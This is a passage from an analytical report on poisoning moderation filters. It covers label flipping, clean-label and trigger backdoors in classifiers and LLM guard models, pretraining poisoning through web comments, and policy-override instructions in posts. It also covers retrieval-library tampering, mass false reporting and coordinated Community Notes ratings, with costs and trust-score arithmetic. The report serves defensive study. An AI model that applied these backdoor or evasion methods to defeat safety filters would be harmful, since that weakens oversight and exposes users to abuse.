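Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on defences. Suppose a learner classifies each of k groups using only that group's examples. With n training examples in total, at least one group has no more than n/k, and an attacker who adds an equal number of falsely labelled examples to that group leaves it with no majority label. With 100,000 posts in 1,000 groups, 100 planted posts are enough to do this. Real neural networks share information between groups, so they don't fully meet the theorem's assumption, and no group's accuracy fell to zero in the experiments.

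The attacker in these studies needs to control very few labels overall but most of the labels in one group. Someone who submits posts for trained reviewers to label would struggle to get hundreds of false labels on one subject. The attack is more plausible when the group is rare in the training data and the labels come from users or a public dataset that anyone can add to.

### The misogyny study

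An attacker can also reuse existing training examples. *The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation* (Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who wants a filter to pass one particular misogynistic comment. The attacker looks for the comment's "opponents", the training examples that push the filter towards the wrong verdict on it, and adds copies or paraphrases of them to the training set.

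The study draws on TracIn, a method for estimating how each training example affects a prediction. One training step on an example z changes the loss on the target comment t by approximately

Δℓ(t) ≈ −η ∇ℓ(t) · ∇ℓ(z)

Here η is the step size, and each gradient ∇ℓ is the direction of parameter change that increases the loss on that example fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z also improves the model's prediction for t. If they point in opposing directions, training on z makes that prediction worse, and z is called an opponent. A typical opponent might be a harmless comment that shares much of the target's vocabulary. If a copy of an opponent keeps the original's label, the attacker doesn't have to falsify anything, and a reviewer who checks the copy will find nothing wrong with it.

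Enneifer and colleagues tested the attack on two datasets and report that a small fraction of malicious examples is "possibly sufficient" to change how a target comment is classified. Performance on other comments stayed almost the same. The attack also transferred between models, so the attacker does not need to know exactly which model the platform uses.

Before the filter is trained, the attacker needs to know which comment to protect. They also need to see the training examples, or a close substitute, and get copies of the chosen ones added. This is realistic for a public dataset that accepts contributions, but much less so for a platform's private data. Removing duplicates would stop exact copies, though probably not good paraphrases. An attacker who only wants to get one comment through would usually find it easier to reword it. Poisoning makes more sense if the exact wording matters,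 as with a slogan that many people will repeat.

### Backdoors and chosen phrases

A backdoor lets the attacker repeatedly get prohibited posts past the filter by adding a chosen feature to them. Researchers measure its success as the share of these posts that the filter passes, and they measure accuracy on ordinary posts separately.

*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) uses the example of hate speech to explain how labels affect a backdoor attack. An attacker who controls the labels can add a trigger to hateful posts and label them acceptable. The network learns to rely on the trigger because nothing else in those posts explains the label, but a reviewer may notice an obviously hateful post with the wrong label. If the labels must be correct, the attacker adds the trigger to harmless posts instead. A reviewer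 sees no mistake, but the network can already recognise these posts as acceptable, so it is less likely to learn the trigger.

Kirci and Gursoy reduced this disadvantage by choosing harmless posts that a stand-in model misjudged or was unsure about. Their tests included a hate-speech dataset with 7,703 training posts, on which a clean BERT model was about 90% accurate. Choosing posts this way made the backdoors more successful than choosing them at random, with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary posts. However, the attacker must be able to read the whole training set to train the stand-in model.

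The feature can also be a trait of writing style. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) tested this with a single trait in correctly labelled film reviews. Poisoning 5% of the training set, about 346 of 6,920 sentences, produced a backdoor that worked on 97% of test sentences. Human checkers missed the poisoned text about 64% of the time, compared with 22% for an older attack that inserted the same odd sentence everywhere. An outsider would struggle to poison 5% of a large platform's data, but might manage it in a small dataset for one language or type of abuse. If some people naturally write in the chosen style, the filter could misjudge their posts too.

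The feature can also be a phrase that other people already use, in which case the attacker doesn't have to write the later posts. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, made a sentiment classifier treat negative sentences as positive whenever they contained a chosen phrase, such as a film title. They added 50 negative sentences containing the phrase, falsely labelled positive, to 67,439 training examples (a poisoning rate of about 0.07%). For each of three phrases, this changed the classification of all 100 test sentences. Overall accuracy fell by at most 0.1 points from 94.8%.

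Wallace and colleagues then replaced every word of the phrase in the planted examples. For one film title, 50 such examples still changed 49% of the verdicts, although a search of the training data for the title would have found none of them. The planted sentences often read oddly, and the attacker needed to know the type of model. The experiment tested only sentiment, but a moderation filter poisoned in a similar way might pass abuse that names a certain politician, or block every post that mentions a protest.

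### FABLE and unequal treatment

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FABLE*, tried to make abusive-language classifiers both less accurate and less fair. They took harmless posts associated with a minority group, inserted a chosen word into each and changed the label to "abusive". They used 16,672 online comments with labels for toxicity and race, and 6,883 tweets with labels for sexism and gender. They measured unfairness with two gaps:

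parity gap = |P(flagged | minority) − P(flagged | majority)|

opportunity gap = |P(flagged | minority, abusive) − P(flagged | majority, abusive)|

The table gives results for an ordinary BERT classifier and for one trained to reduce bias. Accuracy is in per cent and the gaps are in percentage points.

| Classifier and data | Accuracy, before → after | Parity gap, before → after | Opportunity gap, before → after |
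|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, comments | 73.6 → 65.2 | 1.5 → 2.0 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| BERT, tweets | 89.0 → 83.8 | 6.6 → 8.3 | 11.5 → 19.5 |
| Debiased BERT, comments | 72.7 → 64.9 | 1.1 → 10.3 | 1.5 → 11.9 |
| Debiased BERT, tweets | 87.3 → 75.2 | 10.8 → 19.2 | 10.1 → 16.5 |

The attack lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 points, which an ordinary test would reveal, although Liang and colleagues call it imperceptible. The comment classifiers were also weak even without poisoning. Only 27.4% of the comments were toxic, so a filter that passed everything would have been right 72.6% of the time, about as often as the clean BERT models. The ordinary BERT model's parity gap on comments grew by only half a point in a test set of about 3,300 comments, which could be chance. The debiased model's gap grew much more, which is harder to dismiss and suggests that training a model to be fair on clean data may not protect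 it from poisoned data.

Neither gap directly measures how many of the minority's harmless posts the filter blocks, even though the false labels train it to block them. The opportunity gap covers only abusive posts, and it can grow because the filter catches more abuse in one group's posts or because it misses more in the other's. Comparing false positive rates would have tested the attack's main effect more directly.

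Liang and colleagues imagine a rival company's spy inside a platform, who knows the type of model and can read and change the training data and labels. Such a person could exist, perhaps at a firm that labels data under contract, but might also have simpler ways to damage the filter. FABLE's poisoning ratio counts only the minority group's harmless posts. At a ratio of 0.5, the attacker alters half of them, which is a small share of the whole dataset but a lot of work for an outsider.

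### What a test must contain

To notice targeted damage, an operator has to measure accuracy on the targeted kind of post separately, using enough examples. Suppose the filter used to judge 90% of these posts correctly. The number needed to detect a fall from p₀ to p₁ is roughly

n ≈ [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

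| Accuracy on the targeted kind after poisoning | Test posts of that kind needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 20 |
| 80% | about 70 |
| 85% | about 250 |

With the 50 posts in the earlier example, an operator would easily detect a fall of 90 points but could miss a fall of 10. If one post in 10,000 is of the targeted kind, the operator would need about 700,000 random posts to collect 70, so someone has to search for them deliberately. The operator also needs separate counts for harmless and prohibited posts, because a group's abusive posts can't be used to check whether the filter has started blocking its harmless ones.

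The test labels must come from a source that the attacker cannot reach. Developers often split one collection of posts at random into training and test sets. If two thirds of a group's labels in that collection are false, about two thirds of its test labels will be false too. A filter that perfectly learned the false labels would score about 67% on that group, and one that judged every post correctly would score about 33%.

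Checking more groups also produces more false alarms. An operator who checks 32 groups at the 5% significance level should expect one or two alarms for each new version of a clean filter. And the operator has to guess which groups an attacker might choose. A test can detect a backdoor only if some of its posts contain the feature the attacker chose, however many ordinary posts the operator adds.

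### Why contested labels help the attacker

People often disagree in good faith about whether a post is hateful, whereas a label that calls a bank's newsletter spam is plainly wrong. According to United Nations University's *Defining and Detecting Online Misogyny* (2026), researchers don't agree on what online misogyny includes or how to measure it. An attacker who labels a misogynistic comment acceptable may therefore look like a reviewer with a narrower definition. Language models used as moderators have a related weakness. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) describes how made-up objections attributed to an annotator can push them to change their verdicts from hateful to harmless or the reverse.

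Suppose three reviewers label each post by majority vote, and one works for the attacker and always votes "acceptable". Assume an honest reviewer votes "hateful" 95% of the time on a clearly hateful post and 60% of the time on a contested one.

| Type of post | Majority votes "acceptable" with three honest reviewers | With one malicious reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly hateful | 0.7% | 9.8% |
| Contested | 35% | 64% |

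The malicious votes are also harder to recognise on contested posts. On a clearly hateful post, an "acceptable" vote is 20 times as likely to come from the malicious reviewer as from a given honest one, but on a contested post it is only 2.5 times as likely.

Dialect and reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, make this worse. Liang and colleagues cite earlier research in which classifiers were more likely to mark tweets in African-American Vernacular English as abusive. *HateXplain* is a public hate-speech dataset in which several people labelled each post. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on its majority labels systematically misjudge reclaimed slurs and other in-group language. Three attempts to correct the models after training did not restore accuracy on the contested posts. If an attacker mislabels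 such posts, the resulting errors can look like existing bias.

An operator who tries to remove malicious reviewers by excluding anyone who often disagrees with the majority might also exclude honest ones. For example, an honest reviewer from a community that has reclaimed a slur may vote "acceptable" every time the word appears in friendly conversation. Excluding that reviewer would remove some of the few correct labels for those posts, so the attacker would need fewer false labels to outvote the rest.

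## Filters built on large language models

An operator can avoid some disputes over labels by giving a large language model the policy itself. Developers first pretrain such a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, mostly of web pages, and then train it to follow instructions. BERT is also pretrained, but it cannot apply a newly written policy. An operator that uses a large language model needs fewer labelled posts of its own, but it relies more on other people's text and weights (the numbers, also called parameters, that a model learns during training).

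### Guard models and written policies

Developers can fine-tune a language model into a guard model. Astroware's *Halo4B-guard-alpha*, for example, screens users' queries. Astroware made it by fine-tuning Qwen3Guard-4B, a guard model with published weights, on a synthetic dataset. Fine-tuning raised the average F1 score from 0.858 to 0.865. F1 combines the share of flagged queries that were unsafe with the share of unsafe queries that were flagged. Qwen3Guard-4B therefore already had nearly all of the filter's measured ability, and any backdoor in its weights could have carried over to Astroware's model.

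Alternatively, the operator can send the model a written policy along with each item. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with traditional classifiers, which have to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples. The gpt-oss-safeguard models work this way and return their reasoning with each verdict. A video-game forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating, and later change it without retraining the model.

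Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, that answers a yes-or-no question such as whether a post promotes violence. The software reads only the model's raw scores for the two possible answers, a for "yes" and b for "no", and converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

score = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The operator then sets a threshold, as with other learned filters.

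Both companies still used labelled data to build these models. OpenAI trained an internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. Mistral combined public safety datasets with pairs of similar texts, written by a language model, in which only one text broke a given policy.

Traditional classifiers also remain in use. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, which is too slow and expensive to run on everything a large platform receives. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner will check against the policy. If an attacker poisoned one of these classifiers so that it missed prohibited content, Safety Reasoner would never review that content.

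A written policy is short enough for a person to check in full, unlike a million training labels. But *Case as Judge* (2026) reports that small changes in the policy's wording can change the verdict on the same post. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that a policy in a prompt is not a stable enough moderation system on its own, partly because a post can contain instructions meant to override the policy. Such instructions are a form of evasion rather than poisoning, because they leave the model unchanged.

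Operators can also add examples to the prompt. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes prompts that contain both the policy and sample posts that violate or respect it. *Case as Judge* instead proposes a system that relies on a library of past cases. Each case that is similar enough to a new post counts as one vote, and moderators change the policy by editing the labels of stored cases.

### Which routes shrink and which grow

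| What the filter depends on | Who might tamper with it | Risk compared with a classifier trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on the operator's own posts | Reviewers, and users whose reports become labels | Smaller, unless a traditional classifier screens posts first |
| Pretraining text | Anyone who can publish on the web | New |
| Fine-tuning data | Contractors and contributors to public datasets | Remains, but often at another company |
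| Downloaded weights | The publisher, or someone who alters the files | New |
| Stored examples | Anyone whose posts or corrections enter the library | New, and needs no retraining to take effect |

An attacker who publishes poisoned weights controls the entire training process, so the poisoning rate hardly matters. The difficulty is persuading others to use the model.

### The 250-document experiment

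Earlier research on pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controlled a percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is an impractical amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers need that much.

"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, where a token is a word or part of a word. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and on double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a chosen string of characters. Each combination was run three times, for 72 models in total.

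The attack worked on every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Souly and colleagues measured success by the increase in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant noticeably damaged text, and the trigger string raised perplexity by more than 200 in the models trained on 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Without the string, the models wrote normally.

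The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The last column of the table uses the older assumption of 0.1% for documents of the same length.

| Model size | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

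An attacker who must poison a fixed percentage of the training data needs more than 20 times as many documents for the larger model as for the smaller one. If a fixed number of documents is enough, the larger model takes no more than the smaller one, and getting them into its training data may be easier because its developer collects more of the web. Those documents are also harder for a defender to find in the larger dataset. If ordinary documents average 1,000 tokens, someone checking that dataset at random would read about a million documents for each poisoned one.

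### When a count matters and when a share does

SpamBayes illustrates why a fixed number of attack messages can be enough. A word that has never appeared in clean mail scores 0.998 after 101 attack messages, whether the training set holds 10,000 messages or a million, because no clean uses lower its score. The supplier's name in the earlier example already appears in legitimate mail, so the number of attack messages needed grows with the training set. Raising its raw score to 0.5 took 20 attack messages, but would take about 1,900 in a training set 100 times as large with the same proportions.

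A backdoor tied to a rare string is like the unseen word, because the attacker has few or no correct examples to outweigh. A subpopulation attack, such as making a filter block ordinary posts about a well-known religion, is more like changing the score of the supplier's name, because the attacker has to outweigh many correct examples. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, this meant flipping two thirds of the labels in a group. Language models are much more complicated than word counts, but the comparison suggests that the figure of 250 planted examples does not apply to every attack on a filter. The difficulty of a backdoor attack probably depends more on the number of planted examples, and that of a subpopulation attack on the share of the group's examples that the attacker must poison.

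Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with published weights, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They obtained similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

In another experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German weakened slowly as pretraining continued on clean data. Souly and colleagues did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the training that developers normally do afterward, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive.

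### Reaching pretraining data through comments

The 250 documents still have to get into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted on a public web page would get in. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in saved copies of pages, then ran the pages through the text extraction and filtering used for an open training dataset.

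Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the filters for format, language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 into the dataset. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Because most of those pages have no comment section, the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. The real number could be higher, since some sites block automated posts and other developers filter their data differently.

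Combining this estimate with the 250-document result is risky because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than Souly and colleagues' documents. Graf and colleagues' training experiments used larger doses. Their biggest model had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 52 billion tokens, of which at least 0.001% came from planted text. At 50 tokens per comment, that is roughly 10,000 comments in the final dataset.

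The planted text favoured one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the lowest dose, the 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the attacker's brand in 63.7% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction training of both models, the figures were 53.6% and 51.3%. With a dose 100 times as large, the gap after instruction training was still only 2.6 points. Instruction training removed more of the effect from larger models, so this kind of poisoning is less of a concern for a filter built on a fully trained model. Graf and colleagues suggest that languages with less text on the web may be easier to poison.

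### Model size and poisoned fine-tuning

Developers of guard models fine-tune on much smaller datasets, so an attacker needs far fewer examples to make up a noticeable share of the data. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 models with published weights and 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, with up to 100 of them (2%) poisoned. The poisoned examples taught the models to answer harmful requests, to express hostility towards a politician, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year.

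After five passes through the data, larger models had learned more of the harmful behaviour in the first two cases. The trend for insecure code was in the same direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Among Google's Gemma 2 models, however, the larger versions appeared less susceptible. Every training set was the same size, so the experiment cannot show whether the number or the proportion of poisoned examples mattered.

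Bowen and colleagues also tested OpenAI's checks on customers' fine-tuning data. The checks rejected a set of disguised harmful examples, but accepted a dataset that contained 2% such examples and 98% harmless ones. GPT-4o refused 94% of harmful test requests before fine-tuning on this dataset and 4% afterward. The customer was the attacker here, but a developer who unknowingly bought such a dataset might also miss the problem.

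Bowen and colleagues left out false labels because they were studying models that write text. The closest evidence on moderation comes from Gupta and colleagues, who tested much smaller classifiers and found BERT Medium far more vulnerable than BERT Tiny on one group of comments. Both studies suggest that a more capable model learns more from a few bad examples, but neither establishes how size affects a modern guard model's vulnerability to poisoning.

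### Experiments that measured filtering decisions

Poisoning can make a language model write gibberish, favor a brand or give harmful answers, while a poisoned filter gives the wrong verdict on a post. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of failure by creating about 800 models with backdoors from six original models of different sizes. Some learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Others were instructed to classify each message as safe or unsafe, and learned to call harmful messages safe when they contained the trigger.

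In the training data for the classification attack, harmful messages were labeled "safe" if they contained the trigger and "unsafe" if they didn't. Harmless messages were always labeled "safe". Most models in the collection had a poisoning rate of 10%. The training sets were small, with at most about 1,500 clean examples, so this rate meant no more than about 170 poisoned ones.

The table gives the results for the strongest backdoor of each kind in each model.

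| Model | Harmful messages called safe, without trigger | Harmful messages called safe, with trigger | Harmful requests answered, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% | 100% | 38% |
| Qwen3 4B | 1% | 100% | 22% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 14% | 100% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 15% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 70% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 96% | 40% |

Of the six models tested, the two that most readily learned to answer harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, were the hardest to turn into faulty classifiers. A model's vulnerability as a text generator can therefore be a poor predictor of its vulnerability as a filter, though six models are too few to establish a rule. Model size did not predict vulnerability as a filter either.

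Some of the 100% figures are weaker evidence of a targeted attack because strings other than the planted trigger also worked. In the poisoned Qwen3 4B classifier, 97% of random strings also changed the verdict from unsafe to safe, so the model had become generally unreliable, which ordinary testing might reveal. In OLMo 3 7B, 22 other strings worked better than the planted trigger. The attack was more specific to the trigger in Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B.

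Hughes and colleagues also tried to find the triggers as a buyer of the model might, with access to the weights but not to the training data. They added about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, to roughly 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they caused the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, and a real buyer would have to guess it. Three methods that searched for triggers using the model's gradients never found the planted one.

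These were general chat models instructed to classify, not released guard models. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) poisoned a released guard model, Llama Guard 4. Poisoning 1% of its fine-tuning data caused false positive rates of up to 100% on chosen harmless content and false negative rates of up to 96% on harmful content.

When a filter consults stored examples, changing those examples can change its verdicts without any training. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a filter, built at Meta. For each prompt, it retrieves the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones from a library of 7,050 labelled examples, and a fine-tuned language model uses all four to classify the prompt. New examples take effect within minutes or hours, whereas retraining takes days or weeks. This lets Meta correct mistakes quickly, but a planted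 example would take effect just as fast.

Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the filter's library to test how closely the filter followed it. The filter then classified 99.5% of safe prompts as unsafe, but only 12.3% of unsafe prompts as safe. They attribute the difference to the underlying model's safety training, which had already taught it to recognise harmful content. An attacker might therefore find it much easier to get harmless posts blocked than to get harmful ones through.

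An outsider is unlikely to reverse the labels in a whole library. But each verdict depends on only four examples, or 0.06% of the library, so an attacker who cares about one kind of post could target the entries most similar to it. Chen and colleagues did not test such a small change.

None of these experiments tested the whole path from a planted web page to a wrong moderation decision. For such an attack to work, the backdoor would have to survive instruction training and any fine-tuning for moderation, and the attacker would have to influence a verdict without knowing how the operator's prompt was worded. A backdoor that only makes the model produce gibberish might be enough against a guard model that writes out its reasoning, because the operator's software would receive no usable verdict. Whether the post then appeared would depend on how the software handles a missing verdict.

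## User reports and corrections as training labels

Users see a filter's mistakes before its operator does, so most operators give them a button for reporting bad content or marking good content as wrongly filtered. Anyone with an account can produce this feedback data.

### From a click to a label

In email, a report usually counts against a whole campaign, because spammers send many nearly identical messages. *Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor, 2009) describes a reporting system designed for a large email provider and tested offline on a month of real reports. When a user clicks "this is spam", the system computes a signature of the message that stays the same if the spammer changes a few words. It adds up the reports on all messages with that signature. Once the total passes a threshold, the system labels the signature as spam and the filter blocks further copies.

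A click can also lower the sender's reputation or enter a classifier's training set, and at Gmail it did both. A block on a signature or a sender takes effect quickly, and the operator can reverse it by deleting an entry. A classifier changes only at the next training run, but it can then misjudge messages that nobody reported. The distinction isn't sharp, since Taylor and colleagues also describe Gmail's running reputation scores as a simple form of learning.

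On a social network, a report usually starts a review. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (Shim and Jhaver, 2024) explains that platforms use reports to decide which posts to review first, and sometimes limit a post's visibility immediately. The reviewer's decision can then become a training label. An attacker who cannot fool most reviewers can still influence which posts they label. Suppose attackers report 10,000 harmless posts from one community and reviewers wrongly remove 5% of them. If the operator trains the filter on every decision, 9,500 correct labels outweigh 500 false ones. If the operator trains it only on the removed posts and takes acceptable examples from elsewhere, those 500 false labels may be nearly all of the filter's training data from that community.

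### What silence means

Users correct the filter only when they notice a mistake, such as spam in the inbox or a wanted message in the spam folder. They rarely confirm its correct decisions, but training needs examples of those too. A tempting shortcut is to assume that the filter was right about every message that drew no complaint.

If a filter is trained to treat unreported mail as legitimate, and 300 of the 1,000 recipients of a new kind of spam report it, the other 700 copies become examples of legitimate mail. The filter would then estimate a 70% chance that such a message is legitimate. Taylor and colleagues warned of this problem for any new form of spam that fewer than half of its recipients report. Some recipients don't see a way to report spam. Gmail users who read their mail in a separate program, for instance, did not see Google's reporting buttons.

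A lack of corrections is even more misleading in the spam folder, which many people hardly ever open. If a filter wrongly blocks 1,000 copies of a charity's newsletter and 20 recipients move theirs to the inbox, the other 98% appear to be correctly blocked.

The shortage of corrections also gives false ones more influence. In the sample that Zheleva and colleagues studied, users sent about 1.5 million spam reports a day but only 30,000 "not spam" reports. An attacker who added 30,000 false reports of each kind would account for 2% of all spam reports and half of all "not spam" reports.

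Google chose which messages to train on using several rules of thumb that Taylor and colleagues did not publish. They recommended semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled messages and many unlabelled ones, so the operator does not have to treat a message as legitimate just because nobody reported it.

### False "not spam" votes

In June 2010, Microsoft sued a Connecticut spammer and several companies over what it believed to be one of the largest spam attacks ever on its Hotmail service. The company alleged that the defendants had opened millions of accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*). Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that an associate of the spammer had defended the messages by pointing out that many users had moved them from the junk folder to the inbox. If Microsoft's allegations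 were true, the false clicks were used both to influence the filter and to defend the messages.

Attackers can also use accounts that belong to real people. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that spammers were using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on their own messages. The researchers identified 1.1 million suspected accounts. The votes led to spam being mislabeled, which let the spammers' IP addresses keep sending for longer.

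The best-known attempts to change a trained filter in this way targeted Gmail. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate to shift the classifier's boundary between spam and legitimate mail. The article does not report that any attempt succeeded, or how much extra spam reached users, so the campaigns show only that advanced spammers considered the method worth trying. Google may also have missed smaller, less noticeable campaigns.

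### Mass reporting of innocent targets

Other attackers use feedback to get legitimate content punished. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in Google's and Apple's app stores. Bursztein describes a black-market post about using Google's systems against a competitor. Some attackers buy fake likes for an innocent person's photo, hoping the platform will punish the person for cheating.

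Bradbury (2026) reported in *Copyright scammers get Instagram accounts suspended and demand payment* that scammers were filing false copyright complaints against Instagram accounts, then charging the owners to withdraw the complaints. The scam depends on an immediate penalty, so it would work even if Instagram never trained a model on the complaints.

The attack on CNN's app likewise aimed at an immediate loss of ranking, and there is no evidence that either campaign changed a trained filter. Such campaigns could still poison a filter if an operator later trained it on the resulting penalties as examples of abuse. A false label would remain in the records if the victim gave up on appealing, or paid the scammer and the operator never learned why.

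### Coordinated ratings on Community Notes

Community Notes is a system on X in which volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. It works as a learned filter for the notes, because it decides which ones to show using a model fitted to the ratings. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the core model, which Meta also uses. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n, from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful":

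r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the average rating and iᵤ measures how generous the user is. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on a scale of opinion, which usually corresponds to politics. The remaining term, iₙ, is high when people at different points on the scale find the note helpful. X normally shows a note only if iₙ is above about 0.40. A large group with similar views has little effect on iₙ, because the term fᵤfₙ accounts for its support.

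Every rating is training data for this model, so coordinated ratings change it directly. An attacker can give accounts voting histories that make them appear to hold opposing views, then have them all support the same note. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work for X, simulated this attack with X's public data. Among recent notes with at least ten ratings and below-median scores, fewer than ten added ratings could push 7% over the threshold if the attacker's accounts held only positions that the simulated accounts had reached. With a wider range of positions, this rose to 10.7%.

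They estimate that the attack costs about $30 per note, nearly all of it for keeping ten phone-verified accounts for a month. The simulation covered only the core model. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, so an attacker who reused the ten accounts would become easier to detect.

Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* also reports evidence of manipulation on the live system by five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election. The accounts voted against 97% of the corrective notes on the posts they wanted to protect. Notes disappeared at a higher rate than usual from 84 posts by Conservative politicians and party accounts, although some of the group's objections were correct. The five accounts' ratings entered the model's training data, but the only reported effect was on notes on those posts.

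CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) described a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of the channel's X posts as unhelpful. The note disappeared after about a day. CJR found at least 20 similar requests from this channel and another. The note might have disappeared anyway, because notes attract more ratings once they become visible, and some then lose their status.

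### How many accounts an attacker needs

If an operator labels a post as abuse in its training data once the post has 20 reports, 20 coordinated accounts can create a false label. The operator can make this harder by weighting each account's reports by how often the operator's reviewers agreed with that account's past reports. If each of the attacker's accounts has a weight of 0.1, the attacker needs 20/0.1 = 200 accounts.

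Attackers can raise these weights by reporting honestly for a while. In Zheleva and colleagues' system, each reporter has a trust score between 0 and 1, which changes as follows:

after a correct report: new trust = trust + α(1 − trust)

after a wrong report: new trust = trust − β × trust

The system rewards an account at most once per period, such as a day, but penalises every wrong report. With a low α and a high β, trust rises slowly and falls quickly. In the table, the weight is the trust score, α is 0.1, and each account starts with a trust score of 0.1.

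| Days of correct reporting | Weight of each account | Accounts needed to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 200 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 43 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 30 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 23 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 21 |

An attacker who reports correctly for a month removes almost all the protection. This can be easy, because spammers can send spam to their own accounts and be the first to report it. Zheleva and colleagues suggest rewarding a random selection of early reporters to make this tactic less reliable. Attackers who don't want to wait can buy accounts, which Bursztein says are routinely traded on black-market forums. A hijacked account may already have years of honest reports.

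With a β of 0.9, one wrong report would cut a trust score of 0.96 to about 0.10, so an attacker could use each account only once at full strength. But this penalty works only if the operator discovers the report was wrong. In Zheleva and colleagues' system, trusted reporters decide what counts as spam. Users lose trust for calling a message legitimate after the system has labelled it spam, but the basic rules have no matching penalty for falsely reporting legitimate mail.

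Zheleva and colleagues acknowledge that an account could report every message as spam and never lose trust. They are right that this would not help a spammer deliver spam, but it could help someone block a competitor's newsletter. They also note that mailing lists are more exposed than personal mail because many people receive the same message. Once a newsletter is falsely labeled as spam, readers who correctly mark it as legitimate lose trust.

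Stricter settings also exclude honest users. Zheleva and colleagues simulated a system with 15% malicious users, who sometimes reported correctly to gain trust. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.9, almost no malicious users became trusted, but 22% of honest users were excluded. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, every honest user became trusted, but 14% of the trusted group was malicious. Even under the strict settings, more malicious users became trusted when they reported correctly more often.

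Waiting for more trusted reports also slows an operator's response. Cloudmark, an email security company whose service relies on trusted reporters, aims to identify a new spam attack from the first few reports. In Zheleva and colleagues' tests on real data, when one report was enough, 34,803 trusted users caught 43.8% of the spam campaigns that the existing filter had missed. The share fell sharply when the system required more than one report. Their usual threshold was 0.2% of the number of trusted users, or about 70 fully trusted accounts for a group this size.

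### When reputation depends on the crowd

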